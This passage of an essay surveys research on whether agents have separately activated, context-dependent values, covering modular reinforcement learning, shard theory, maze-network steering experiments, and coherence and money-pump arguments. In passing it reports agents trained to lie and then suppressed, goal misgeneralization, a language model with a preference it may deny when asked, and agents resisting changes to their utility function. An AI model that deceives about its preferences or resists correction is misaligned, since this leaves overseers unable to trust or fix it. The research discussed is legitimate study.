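The trap can occur even when the agent could achieve every end. In another example, an agent stands against a wall with three fruits around it, each two moves away in a different direction. It could collect all of them, but a step towards one takes it further from the other two. With γ at 0.9, the learners' values sum to 0.9 + 2 × 0.729 = 2.358 for a step towards any fruit and 3 × 0.81 = 2.43 for walking into the wall, so the agent walks into the wall indefinitely.

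Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars studied the problem in 2003 under the name Q-decomposition. They corrected it by having each learner estimate its own reward under the policy that the whole agent follows. Suppose the two learners start with the estimates in the table. After each wait, each learner replaces its estimate for waiting with 0.9 times its estimate for the agent's next action. While the agent keeps waiting, the sum for waiting falls from 1.8 to 1.62 after one update and to 0.96 after six, at which point going left or right looks better. If the agent settles on going left, the food learner estimates 0.9 for waiting and the company learner estimates 0, so the sum for waiting is 0.9, which is less than the 1 for going left.

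The same problem affects Pope and Turner's picture of values as bidding for plans. If each value bids as though it will control everything the agent does afterwards, the bids can favour a delay that serves none of them. To avoid this, each bid has to account for the other values' influence. An agent that is hungry and lonely but does nothing may therefore have ordinary desires for food and company, and be wrong only about what it will do next.

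Designers accept this risk because separate learners have less to learn. Laroche and colleagues tested their methods on a maze game with 75 places where a fruit might be and two moving ghosts, which gives about 10²⁸ possible states. A learner assigned to one of those places can ignore the other 74. But Russell and Zimdars's correction is guaranteed to find the best policy only when every learner sees the full state. The learners in the maze saw only part of it, yet Laroche and colleagues still got high scores by having each learner predict the joint policy.

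### Keeping the parts apart

Successor features, which André Barreto and colleagues introduced in 2017, build on the fact that returns add up for a fixed policy. A feature is anything the reward may depend on, such as food or company. For each policy it has learned, the agent stores the discounted amount of each feature that it expects to get. When it receives a new task in the form of weights, it multiplies and adds:

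expected return = w(food) · expected food + w(company) · expected company.

Suppose one policy takes the agent to a canteen, where it expects 3 units of food and 1 of company, and another takes it to a friend's house, where it expects 1 unit of food and 4 of company. With equal weights of 1, the friend's house scores 5 and the canteen 4. If the weight of food doubles, the canteen scores 7 and the friend's house 6. The agent can then switch policies without further training, as Vamplew and colleagues want.

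This design also avoids the waiting trap, even if the agent learned one policy for food alone and one for company alone. The agent adds up the features within each policy before it compares policies. It expects 0.9 units of food and no company from waiting and then going left, and the reverse from waiting and then going right. Neither plan is worth more than 0.9, so the agent doesn't wait.

The formula looks like the gated one, with weights in place of gates, but the weights normally stay the same throughout a task. If they change partway through, the stored predictions can mislead the agent. For example, an agent might plan a route past the sweets, assuming it will keep walking. If seeing them raises the weight of sweetness, the agent makes Omar's mistake. To predict its own behaviour, it also needs to know when its weights will change.

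Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, propose dropping reward altogether. They imagine a honey badger that has to bring honey and flowers to a friend without dying of thirst on the way. For each goal, their agent stores the probability of reaching it without breaking a constraint, along with where and when it would do so. It can chain these predictions, so a 0.9 chance of reaching the lake alive and a 0.8 chance of getting from there to its friend give a 0.72 chance of doing both. An expected return of 0.72, by contrast, could come from any mixture of honey, water and flowers. Ringstrom and Schrater conclude that maximising reward conflicts with keeping an agent's goals modular and its plans interpretable. Their argument is about how the agent plans, and the badger's choices might still maximise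 some reward over a sufficiently detailed state.

Separate parts also let a designer switch one off. *Strategy Masking* (2025) trains agents on a reward divided into parts. It explicitly teaches them an unwanted behaviour, in this case lying, and suppresses it after training. The agents lied less and could still do their tasks well. This resembles the removal test for whether two parts are separate. Suppressing the behaviour could go wrong if the other parts had learned their predictions under a policy that included lying, because those predictions would then be out of date.

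Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) make the most direct comparison between one learner and several in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*. Their simulated agent moves around a grid containing four resources and must keep four internal levels near a set point of 5. Each level starts at 0.5 and falls slightly with every step. One version has a single neural network, whose reward is the reduction in a combined drive, calculated with Keramati and Gutkin's formula. The other has a separate network and reward for each need. It adds up the networks' estimates of each action's value and picks the action with the highest total. Each version has about 1.09 million adjustable parameters in total.

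The single network did better the longer it acted mostly at random at the start. The modular agent matched or beat the best single networks with only 1 per cent of its actions random throughout. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that pursuing one need helps the agent explore for the others, since an agent that goes looking for water also learns what else is near the water. The modular agent also brought its levels to the set point sooner.

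Halfway through the 30,000 steps, the researchers fixed the fourth level at 20, a value neither agent had seen. The modular agent kept the other three levels steady, while the single network's levels drifted and didn't clearly recover.

The two agents differed in their reward functions as well as their number of networks. The combined drive is the square root of the summed fourth powers of the distances from the set points, whereas each module's drive is its own distance squared. Fixing one level at 20 puts it 15 units from its set point, and 15⁴ is 50,625. If another level is 1 unit too low, correcting it lowers the combined drive from √50,626 to √50,625, a reward of about 0.002. The matching module gets a reward of 1 for the same correction. The single network therefore received almost no reward for correcting the other three levels. Measuring how much of the difference in results was due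 to separate learning would require training the single network on the plain sum of the modules' rewards.

The modules also learned as if each would control all later actions, the assumption that causes the waiting trap. Dulberg and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.5 because it suited the single network best. At 0.5, waiting between food and a friend is worth as much as going to either, so 0.5 is just low enough to avoid the trap. A modular agent with a higher discount factor might do worse.

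*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), a journal article by the same researchers, extends the comparison to a variety of environments. Modular agents again explored without prompting, coped better with changes, and controlled their levels better as the number of needs grew. The article attributes the last two advantages to the extra exploration and to more efficient representations. If that is right, separate modules can help an agent learn even when a single summed reward could express all its preferences.

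In some recent systems the parts are closer to what people ordinarily call values. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Values and Behavior*, built an agent for a simulated household with seven values, including achievement, stimulation and stewardship, which they adapted from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. A language model proposes goals, and a conventional planner works out the actions. The agent tries to maximise

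w₁·ΔV₁ + w₂·ΔV₂ + … + w₇·ΔV₇

added up over everything it does, where ΔVᵢ is what an action adds to value i. These gains depend on the context. Reading a book in a dark room adds to the value the researchers call enrichment only if the agent has switched on the light, and cleaning the same table again adds less each time.

The weights, however, are fixed. They make up the agent's "persona", which the researchers can change without altering the rest of the system. Keeping the gains separate also lets them see which value an action served. But a value can't become more active in this agent. If a meal is worth more to the agent when it is hungry, that is because the meal does more good then, not because the agent cares more about food.

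Zhang and colleagues' agent should therefore choose a snack for next week based on how hungry it expects to be then, whereas present hunger also affected the choices of Read and van Leeuwen's office workers.

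## Does learning from reward produce separately activated values?

Zhang and colleagues chose their agent's seven values, and Dulberg and colleagues gave each of their agent's needs its own network. According to shard theory, reward can produce separate values without such design. Pope and Turner use the example of a baby who comes to value juice to explain how this might happen.

### From a taste of sugar to a value for juice

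Pope and Turner assume that the detailed wiring of the cortex is close to random at first, that the brain constantly learns to predict what it will sense next, and that reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to it, making them more likely in similar circumstances.

Suppose a baby is born with a circuit that produces reward when she is hungry and tastes sugar. She happens to grab a pouch of apple juice and sip from it. The reward strengthens the link between seeing a pouch in front of her and reaching for it. At this stage she has only a reflex, which does nothing when the pouch is out of sight.

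Meanwhile, by learning to predict, she has formed a rough model of the room, including things she can't currently see. One day she turns round when there is a pouch behind her. Seeing it triggers the reflex, and she tastes sugar. This reward also strengthens her tendency to turn round when her model represents juice as being behind her. Later she learns to plan by imagining what her actions will lead to. The computations that grew out of these rewards then favour plans that end in juice, and together they make up her juice shard.

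The reward strengthened the thoughts that came before it. Those were about juice, not her reward circuit, so the shard steers her toward juice rather than reward. Years later, she could perhaps stimulate the circuit with a wire in her brain, but the juice shard would weigh against this because she would expect to drink less juice afterwards. Pope and Turner accept that people can also come to value rewarding experiences for their own sake.

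This account gives a clear reason why values would depend on context, since reward mainly strengthens a response for circumstances like those in which it occurred. It gives less reason to expect values to activate independently. If the baby's father always hands her the juice, the same rewards strengthen her responses to the juice and to him, and the sight of him may later activate both values. Whether the two values activate separately depends on how often she encounters the juice and her father apart from each other.

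Pope expects artificial networks to learn in a similar way. On AXRP, he pointed out that language models, like brains, learn mostly by prediction and a little from reward. Models usually receive the reward at the end of training, whereas people receive it throughout their lives. But he noted that researchers have also tried including human preferences from the start of training.

### Objections to the theory

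In a critical summary of shard theory from 2022, the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan objected that the theory has no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding the shards in a given agent. Pope and Turner define a shard in terms of computations that grew out of *similar* rewards, but they don't specify how similar the rewards must be. We can't count the baby's values without a standard of similarity, because she has one shard for sweet drinks under a loose standard and separate shards for apple juice and orange juice under a strict one.

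When a reader of Pope and Turner's essay asked for falsifiable predictions, the reply was that the best way to refute the theory is to disprove its assumptions, for instance by showing that the brain doesn't learn by reinforcement. But the assumptions could all be true of a brain whose values never switched on and off separately.

Another reader asked what shard theory adds to the statement that a neural network estimates value, and drew a comparison with AlphaGo, a program that learned to play Go using one network to propose moves and another to judge positions. Such networks already respond differently in different situations, whether or not they contain shards. Turner has answered a related criticism, that shard theory only restates the common view of networks as bundles of rules of thumb. He said he is interested in how simple rules interlock and gradually build up into intelligence.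 Shard theory also differs in a way that experiments could detect, because a network can be sensitive to context without having independently activated parts.

Some critics say that most of what is true in shard theory is old. Kaj Sotala had already described the mind as a set of subagents whose bids compete for control, with reinforcement affecting which bids succeed. Chan admitted that he should have taken this work into account. Readers also mentioned the neuroscientist Stephan Guyenet's description of the lamprey, a jawless fish. One region of its brain bids for fleeing and another for tracking prey, and the strongest bid gets control of the muscles. Each region collects the information that sets its own bid, so the sight of a predator raises the bid for fleeing.

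Shard theory could be true without being original, but separately activated drives in an animal are weak evidence for it. In the lamprey, for example, evolution may have supplied such drives without any learning from reward.

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that human values are highly heritable. Turner had already answered this kind of objection in reply to another reader. He said that mathematical ability also seems to be heritable, although the genes probably don't contain any mathematics. They may instead affect how a brain region learns or how it is initially wired. Similarly, a gene that made sugar taste better could make some babies more attached to juice. This is a good answer, because heritability measures how far genetic differences account for differences between people, not whether genes specify a value directly.

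However, the answer makes the theory harder to test, because predicting someone's values now requires knowing their innate rewards as well as their experiences. Steven Byrnes said he would withhold judgement until somebody specified what those rewards are. When a reader asked how simple rewards could lead to romantic jealousy, Turner said he didn't know, but suggested imitation and bad experiences of ending up alone as possible sources.

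### A network that looks for cheese

Researchers know an artificial network's whole history of reward and can examine the trained network directly. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), a study Turner supervised, examines a network that steers a mouse through mazes. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained it earlier, with a reward of 10 whenever the mouse reached a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right, but in the tests it could be anywhere.

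Mini and colleagues analysed 5,239 runs in which the paths to the cheese and the top-right corner split at a fork. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. In the others it often went towards the corner, although in some mazes it reached neither.

Three distances predicted with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese. It was more likely to reach it when the cheese was near the corner, few steps from the fork, or close to the fork in a straight line. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network pursues several goals, depending on the context.

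A fixed utility function could explain the first two effects without a gate. Suppose cheese is worth 6 points, and the mouse loses a point for every square between the corner and where it ends up. Reaching the cheese ends the run, so the mouse should go for cheese that is less than 6 squares from the corner and otherwise go to the corner. If the mouse also loses points for each step, the number of steps from the fork matters too.

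The effect of straight-line distance is harder to explain this way. Cheese just behind a wall may be two squares from the fork in a straight line but thirty steps away by path, and if the mouse valued cheese equally everywhere, only the thirty steps should affect its choice. The network receives a picture of the whole maze, so it can detect distant cheese too. Turner proposed looking for this effect before the project began, because he reasoned that nearby cheese would activate the value more strongly. The result therefore counts as a successful prediction for shard theory.

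But the effect is small. Without the straight-line distance, prediction accuracy falls only from 82.4 to 81.7 per cent. Among 13 networks from different versions of the training, including this one, the effect went in the expected direction in nine, was absent in three, and was reversed in one. The network might also be using straight-line distance as a rough estimate of the number of steps, in which case its estimate of the route would be wrong but the value it places on cheese would not vary.

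Mini and colleagues then examined the 128 channels about halfway through the network. Each channel is a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. In 11 of the channels, high numbers marked the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced the numbers in these 11 channels with those from a different maze. When the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, the most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the move changed in only 11 per cent.

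Raising a single number in one of these channels often drew the mouse to the corresponding place, as if cheese were there. Moving the actual cheese worked better, so other parts of the network must also track its location.

The researchers also recorded the network's activity with and without cheese in the maze, and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector from the activity made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the corner made the mouse more likely to go there, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to do so. When they subtracted the cheese vector and added the corner vector at the same time, the mouse ignored the cheese and was drawn to the corner. The researchers were surprised that the two changes did not interfere with each other.

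This result may not be evidence of two separate values, because subtracting the cheese vector seems to change the network's information about the maze. The subtraction often has the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture. Similarly, if we convinced Mara that her friend was away, she would stay at home, but her interest in company would be as strong as before. A gate for cheese would have to reduce its attraction wherever the cheese was, but a vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of the same position.

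We also can't easily tell from the mouse's choices at a fork whether its attraction to the corner stayed the same, because those choices show only the ratio between the two attractions, as with Mara's interests in food and company. One could test this by making the same subtraction in a maze without cheese and checking whether the mouse is still drawn to the corner as strongly.

The experiments show that the network has a partly separate mechanism for locating cheese. This is compatible with two independently activated goals, but also with a single policy that uses the cheese's position as one of its inputs.

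### Which features does a learner come to value?

Even if reward creates values, it isn't obvious what they will be about. In the video game CoinRun, the coin that earns the reward is normally at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent can succeed by always running right. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) reports signs that the internal state of an agent trained on this game doesn't represent the coin at all. If so, rewarding the agent for reaching coins didn't make it value coins. Shard theory can allow for this, since the coin played no part in the computations that led to the reward, but we would like to know in advance which features will matter.

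*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied this question with mazes that contain coloured shapes. Brown and Young trained 12 agents to reach one kind of object, such as a red cross, and trained another 96 on one kind of object and then on a second. They then had each agent choose between the two objects in each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that the agent had never encountered.

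The agents' choices in these new situations were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, so that the difference between two scores determines how often the agent chooses one object over the other. The agent chooses the higher-scoring object about 73 per cent of the time when the difference is 1 point, and about 88 per cent when it is 2 points. Scores based on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs.

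Shape usually mattered more than colour. Values from the first stage of training persisted through the second, even when the second object had neither the colour nor the shape of the first. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more, and valued the new feature less than it otherwise would have.

Brown and Young explain these results with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training on an object raises its total value towards a fixed target, and more of the increase goes to the more noticeable features. For example, suppose the target is 4, all values start at 0, and shape receives three quarters of every increase. An agent trains on red crosses and then on red rings:

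| | After red crosses | After red rings |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1.75 |
| Cross | 3 | 3 |
| Ring | 0 | 2.25 |

When the second stage begins, a red ring is already worth 1 because it is red. That leaves 3 points to learn, and the ring shape gets 2.25 of them. If the second object had been a black ring, the shape would have got 3. Training on the red rings first would have swapped the values of the two shapes, giving 3 for rings and 2.25 for crosses.

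In the full model, training on one feature can also directly affect the value of another. After Brown and Young fitted the model to agents with one stage of training, it predicted the preferences of agents with two stages. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so the order seems to have a fairly small effect overall.

These results support shard theory's claim that past rewards leave behind values that later training doesn't erase. But the values didn't form independently, because an existing value for red reduced what the agent learned about rings. After training, a fixed sum of feature values, with no gates, described the agents' choices well.

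That may be partly because of how Brown and Young measured preferences. They ran each pair of objects 100 times in different mazes and recorded how often the agent reached each object first. If an agent went for crosses when they were nearby and rings when they were not, the experiment would have recorded only the average. Detecting gates would require fitting separate scores for near and distant objects.

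### Do language models have consistent preferences?

A similar question arises for language models, which produce text and can state preferences about almost anything. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The predicted probability of choosing x over y is

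P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ converts the difference into a probability, with 0 giving 50 per cent.

Larger models' choices fitted such utilities better and were less often circular. For the largest models, the probability that three outcomes formed a circle was under 1 per cent. The utility that larger models gave to a lottery was also closer to its expected utility. Mazeika and colleagues could estimate a model's utilities from a weighted sum of its internal activity levels.

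They conclude that value systems have emerged in these models. The consistency is impressive, but it doesn't show that a model has a single value. If "good for health" and "good for freedom" could each be read from the model's activity as a weighted sum, any fixed linear combination of the two would also be a weighted sum of that activity, so the measurement would succeed whether the model stored one overall utility or several separate ones.

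It is also unclear how much of this comes from reward. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had similar utilities, and suspect this is because the models learned from much of the same text. A model may pick up many of its preferences while learning to predict text, before it receives any reward.

The method also removes some effects of context. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders and averaged the answers. If a model chooses x 90 per cent of the time when it comes first and 50 per cent when it comes second, the average is 70 per cent. A utility function can match that figure exactly, although the model doesn't choose x at that rate in either order. Averaging is sensible if the order is only a nuisance, and larger models were more consistent across versions of a question. But testing whether context changes preferences requires the separate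 figures.

Other results in the study suggest that context does matter. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, but Mazeika and colleagues note that it may deny this preference if asked directly. When models answered open-ended questions, even the largest picked their highest-utility option only a little over 60 per cent of the time. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell also reported in 2025 that models' answers to questions about cultural values varied greatly with how the questions were presented.

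Real conversations show another kind of variation. In 2025 Anthropic analysed several hundred thousand conversations with its model Claude and identified more than 3,000 values in the model's replies. Claude emphasised healthy boundaries when people asked for relationship advice, and historical accuracy when they asked about controversial events. But this could happen without any gates, because healthy boundaries are more relevant to relationships than to historical events, just as Mara has no reason to think about company when she chooses her breakfast alone.

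A better test would keep the options the same and change the conversation that comes before them. Suppose a model chooses to fund a clinic over a library more often after a long conversation about illness. If the conversation contained no new information about the clinic, the model's interest in health has probably become more active relative to its interest in the library. To see which interest changed, we could also ask it to choose between the library and a park. If its preference between those two stays the same, the simplest explanation is that only its interest in health changed.

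### How could one find a shard?

In *Operationalizing the definition of a shard*, Drori suggests a way to answer the objection that nobody can say how to find a shard. When a network learns from reward, each training step changes its parameters slightly. Drori proposes recording these changes and training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to learn a list of recurring patterns and reconstruct each change from a few of them. Each pattern would then count as a shard, and two training steps would count as similar if they used the same pattern.

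One obstacle is that a full record of a single change to the maze network contains 3.5 million numbers, one for each parameter. That is about a hundred times as many as the 32,768 numbers that Mini and colleagues examined halfway through the network. Drori suggests studying only some of the parameters, or training the autoencoder while the main network is still learning, so that only recent changes have to be stored. Another possible obstacle is that a few patterns might not be enough to reconstruct each change. But Drori cites a 2025 study by Mukherjee and colleagues which found that learning from reward makes very sparse changes to language models, and this gives some hope that a few patterns will be enough.

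Even if Drori's method works, its patterns may not correspond to separate values, because they show which changes occurred together during training. An agent that trains only on red crosses always learns about red and crosses together, so the autoencoder might find one pattern for both. Yet Brown and Young's agents responded to colour and shape separately when they met new objects. Conversely, an agent might learn one value in several ways and so have several patterns for it. The method could identify candidate values, but we would still need to check how they affect behaviour.

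The most direct check is to change the activation of one value and see whether the others stay the same. We could try this on one of Brown and Young's agents that has trained on black crosses and then on red rings. Suppose we can identify the internal activity through which crosses attract it. We would weaken that activity and repeat the 276 choices. Crosses should become less attractive in every colour and at every position. Otherwise, we may only have made them harder to detect. In the 190 pairs without a cross, the agent should choose as before. We would then do the same for rings.

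If the other choices also changed, the two values might share a mechanism, or our intervention might have damaged the network. To distinguish these explanations, we could make equally large changes to randomly chosen parts of the network. Mini and colleagues used this kind of control when they replaced the numbers in 11 random channels.

Passing this test would show that an experimenter can change one value without changing the others. Independent activation also requires that ordinary circumstances can do this. We could move a cross closer to the agent and check whether the activity for crosses rises while the activity for rings stays the same. If the agent then chose the cross more often but the activity for crosses didn't rise, something else, such as the shorter route, would have to explain the change.

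## Would an agent with context-gated values settle on one fixed utility function?

If the test on crosses and rings showed that an agent has values that switch on and off separately, the agent still might not stay that way. Preferences that reverse with the context can make an agent lose things it always wants, so an agent that understands and can change itself has a reason to stop the reversals.

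### A money pump for gated values

Mara has booked a table for one at a good restaurant on Saturday, but she could spend the evening at her friend's instead. The restaurant scores 4 for food and her friend's house scores 3 for company. Her gate for company is always 1. Her gate for food is 1 when she is hungry and 0.5 when she is full, and her present hunger affects her plans for Saturday too. The two evenings are then worth:

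| | Restaurant | Friend's house |
|---|---|---|
| Mara is hungry | 4 | 3 |
| Mara is full | 2 | 3 |

A pound is worth 0.1 points to her in either state. Suppose someone offers to arrange a swap whenever she likes, for £1 each time. On Monday she pays to change to her friend's house after breakfast, when she is full, and pays to change back before dinner, when she is hungry. If she repeats this daily, by Friday evening she has paid £10 and has the booking she started with. Decision theorists call this a money pump. She would have done better to refuse every offer, whether we judge by her hungry gates or her full ones.

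Any fixed gate for food would have protected her. At 0.9 she would always choose the restaurant, and at 0.6 she would always choose her friend's house. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* makes a similar argument about someone who wastes time on taxi rides because their preferences between cities are circular. The argument is only for having some consistent order, whichever city comes first.

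The £10 counts as a loss because Mara cares about money in both states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* points out that some people may be too fragmented over time to have lasting concerns of this kind, in which case inconsistency may be inevitable.

Many reversals are harmless. The LessWrong Wiki's *Dynamic inconsistency* contrasts two people. One resolves on Tuesday not to drink whisky before the weekend, then drinks it on Wednesday. The other doesn't want to swim on Tuesday but swims on Wednesday, and may just have been tired the day before. If Mara's booking were for tonight, her hunger would likewise be a good reason to prefer the restaurant. The pump works because Monday's hunger makes no difference to Saturday's dinner. She could escape it by weighing food according to how hungry she expects to be on Saturday. She would then have a fixed utility function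 that treats context as part of the outcome, and food would still matter more at some meals than at others.

### Dai's challenge and Turner's answer

Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory and AI, objected to shard theory by asking whether an agent made of shards wouldn't eventually work out a utility function as a compromise between them, unless one group of shards overpowered the rest. A single function that represented all the values would ensure that they never interfered with each other again, even in unforeseen situations, and would make it easier for the agent to merge with similar agents.

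Dai added that a utility function is the only carrier of value we know of that preserves itself. An agent that judges every plan by one function will normally reject a plan to replace that function, because its successor would then pursue something else. Mara's gates don't have this stability. If she could fix her gate for food permanently, she would fix it at 1 if she chose while hungry and at 0.5 if she chose while full. Dai objects that nobody knows what an agent without fixed values will want in the long run, though he doesn't recommend giving an AI fixed values in present circumstances.

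Turner grants much of this. He imagines caring about dogs in some situations and diamonds in others. If thoughts of dogs distract him from his work, he may end up with fewer dogs as well as fewer diamonds, so both values give him a reason to change. He expects many shard-based minds to become expected utility maximisers, but considers this a mild claim. In his view, a utility function is a measure that an agent makes for its own use. The agent would therefore reject a function if it could foresee that maximising that function would lead to results that are abhorrent by its present values, such as a universe filled with tiny objects that barely count as dogs or diamonds.

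Turner's essay *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) describes how such a change might happen in an AI trained to value diamonds. The AI values acquiring diamonds, and this value is active in most situations. It also values looking at diamonds, but that value is active only when some are nearby. The AI might go and look at a nearby diamond and miss a brief opportunity to acquire 100 more elsewhere. If it took the opportunity first and looked afterwards, both values would be satisfied at least as well. Turner calls an agreement to make such improvements a "values handshake", and in his story it produces a single utility function that is active in every situation.

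Dai and Turner therefore agree that a reflective agent would have reason to remove reversals that leave it worse off. The remaining disputes are whether this pressure is strong enough to produce a completely fixed utility function, whether that function would preserve every value, and whether separately activated parts would still compute it.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about how to combine the interests of different people, which suggests what form an agreement would take. *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains the proof with an example in which Ann and Bob will each receive a piece of fruit. Both like bananas best and coconuts least.

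The theorem assumes that Ann's ranking of lotteries, Bob's ranking and the overall ranking all satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. It also assumes ex-ante Pareto, which means that if one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

Suppose Ann and Bob each value fruit on a scale from 0 for a coconut to 1 for a banana. Ann values an apple at 0.5, and Bob values a strawberry at 0.8. On the overall scale, the outcome is worth 0 if both get coconuts, 1 if both get bananas, 0.6 if Ann gets a banana and Bob a coconut, and 0.4 for the reverse.

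Ann is indifferent between an apple and an even chance of a banana or a coconut. If Bob gets a coconut either way, the two options must be equally good overall. Giving Ann an apple and Bob a coconut is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. By the same reasoning, giving Bob a strawberry and Ann a coconut is worth 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32.

Now compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the other, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Each person has the same chances in both tosses, so by ex-ante Pareto the tosses are equally good overall. If x is the overall value of the apple and the strawberry together, then

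0.5x + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.32.

So x is 0.62, which is Ann's utility times 0.6 plus Bob's utility times 0.4. The same argument works for any fruit, so the overall utility is always a weighted sum.

To apply the theorem to Mara, we replace Ann and Bob with food and company. The two coin tosses are then the ones in Fishburn's test for an additive utility function. Mara failed that test by preferring the toss that gave her both or neither. She therefore violates ex-ante Pareto among her values, unless we count sharing a meal as a third value.

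Context-gated values conflict with a different premise of the theorem, that the agent has one overall ranking of lotteries for all contexts. A positive gate doesn't change how a value ranks lotteries, so the values for food and company can each satisfy the axioms as their gates change. Within any one context, the overall ranking can satisfy them too, with the gates at that moment as its weights. But whether the agent will ever have one ranking for all contexts is in dispute. Harsanyi's result describes the form an agreement among the values would take, but it doesn't show that they will reach one, and it doesn't determine the weights.

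Some shards may have no ranking of lotteries. Pope and Turner estimated that most shards are optimisers only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is. A reflex for grabbing visible juice does not rank a 60 per cent chance of juice against a certain sip of water.

Others doubt that the overall ranking should satisfy the axioms. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, imagines Alice and Bob, whose utilities are each proportional to how much cake they get. If they maximise a weighted sum of their utilities, whoever has the larger weight gets all the cake, and if the weights are equal, every division is equally good. They might prefer to toss a coin for it, but an expected utility maximiser can't prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, rejects the independence axiom, which rules out this preference, because he thinks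 rational agents should be able to commit to fairness.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) answers a similar case by redescribing the outcomes. A mother tosses a coin to decide which child gets a treat. Because she cares about fairness, a child getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from the same child getting it unfairly. This saves the axiom, but the mother's utility now includes fairness, which is not part of either child's utility. Merging values could likewise produce a concern that was not part of any of the original values.

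### Planning around the reversals

The pump that cost Mara £10 works only if she doesn't look ahead. In sophisticated choice, an agent predicts what it will do at the last step, then at the step before, and so on back to the present. Mara knows on Friday morning that she will be hungry that evening and want the restaurant. A swap would last only until then, so she refuses to pay for it. The same reasoning applies to the earlier days, so she keeps her booking without paying anything.

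Foresight doesn't always protect her, though. Suppose that on Sunday evening, when she is hungry, she can pay £5 to make her restaurant booking unchangeable. If she declines, she can pay £5 on Monday morning, when she is full, for an unchangeable evening at her friend's house. There will be no other offers. On Monday she would accept, because her friend's house less £5 would be worth 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 to her and the restaurant only 2. She foresees this on Sunday, but while hungry she values her friend's house less £5 at 2.5 and the restaurant less £5 at 3.5. So she pays £5 for a booking she could have kept for free by refusing both offers.

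Gustafsson uses the same kind of trap against someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. This person starts with A and pays to keep it, because they foresee that they would otherwise end up with B. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz instead traps a sophisticated agent by having an exploiter keep repeating the offers that the agent rejects. But Rabinowicz doubts that exploitability is enough to show that circular preferences are irrational.

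Gustafsson thinks it does show this, but his argument doesn't apply directly to Mara, because he assumes that the agent's preferences never change. He relies on this assumption in his reply to Brian Hedden, who compared the victim of a money pump to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, each player chooses sensibly but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Gustafsson answers that the players want different things, whereas his agent wants the same things at every moment. Mara wants different things when she is hungry and when she is full, so Hedden's comparison fits her, and she may lose £5 without making a mistake in either state.

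She could also decide on Sunday to keep the restaurant booking, and stick to this on Monday morning even though she would then rather accept the offer. This is called resolute choice. Rabinowicz accepts that a resolute agent can't be exploited, but he argues that rationality doesn't require agents to be resolute, because its requirements apply to each act separately rather than to the whole sequence. Gustafsson objects that it is irrational to follow a plan when, all things considered, one prefers not to. If adopting the plan changes the agent's preferences, he counts that as a success for the money-pump argument, because the agent had to give up its original preferences to avoid exploitation.

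When an agent with gated values changes its preferences in this way, it merges those values on a small scale. Mara has fixed how she trades off food against company on Saturday, but hunger can still influence her other choices.

### How strong is the pressure?

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no theorem proves that an agent must maximise expected utility or else risk losing something for nothing, although writers on AI safety have often cited "coherence theorems" that supposedly do. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for instance, gives the axioms an agent's preferences must satisfy if a utility function is to represent them, but it isn't about losses. Money-pump arguments are, but they need further assumptions about how the agent acts.

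Thornley shows that one of these assumptions is doubtful for agents with incomplete preferences. Such an agent can adopt a policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. If the would-be emigrant follows this policy and turns down the chance to move abroad with an extra £100 a year, they won't later agree to move without the £100. They had no preference between staying and moving without the money, so the policy doesn't require them to act against any preference.

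The policy is harder for Mara to follow. By Monday evening she has given up the restaurant and is hungry. To follow the policy, she must refuse to take the restaurant back at a total loss of £2, even though she now prefers taking it back to going to her friend's house. Thornley's argument is therefore a better defence of incomplete preferences than of context-gated values.

One critic replied that Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem was too strict, since the phrase can also cover less formal results about agents that avoid defeating themselves. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) had already described a force that pushes agents toward goal-directed behavior, which is a more modest claim than a proof that they will become goal-directed.

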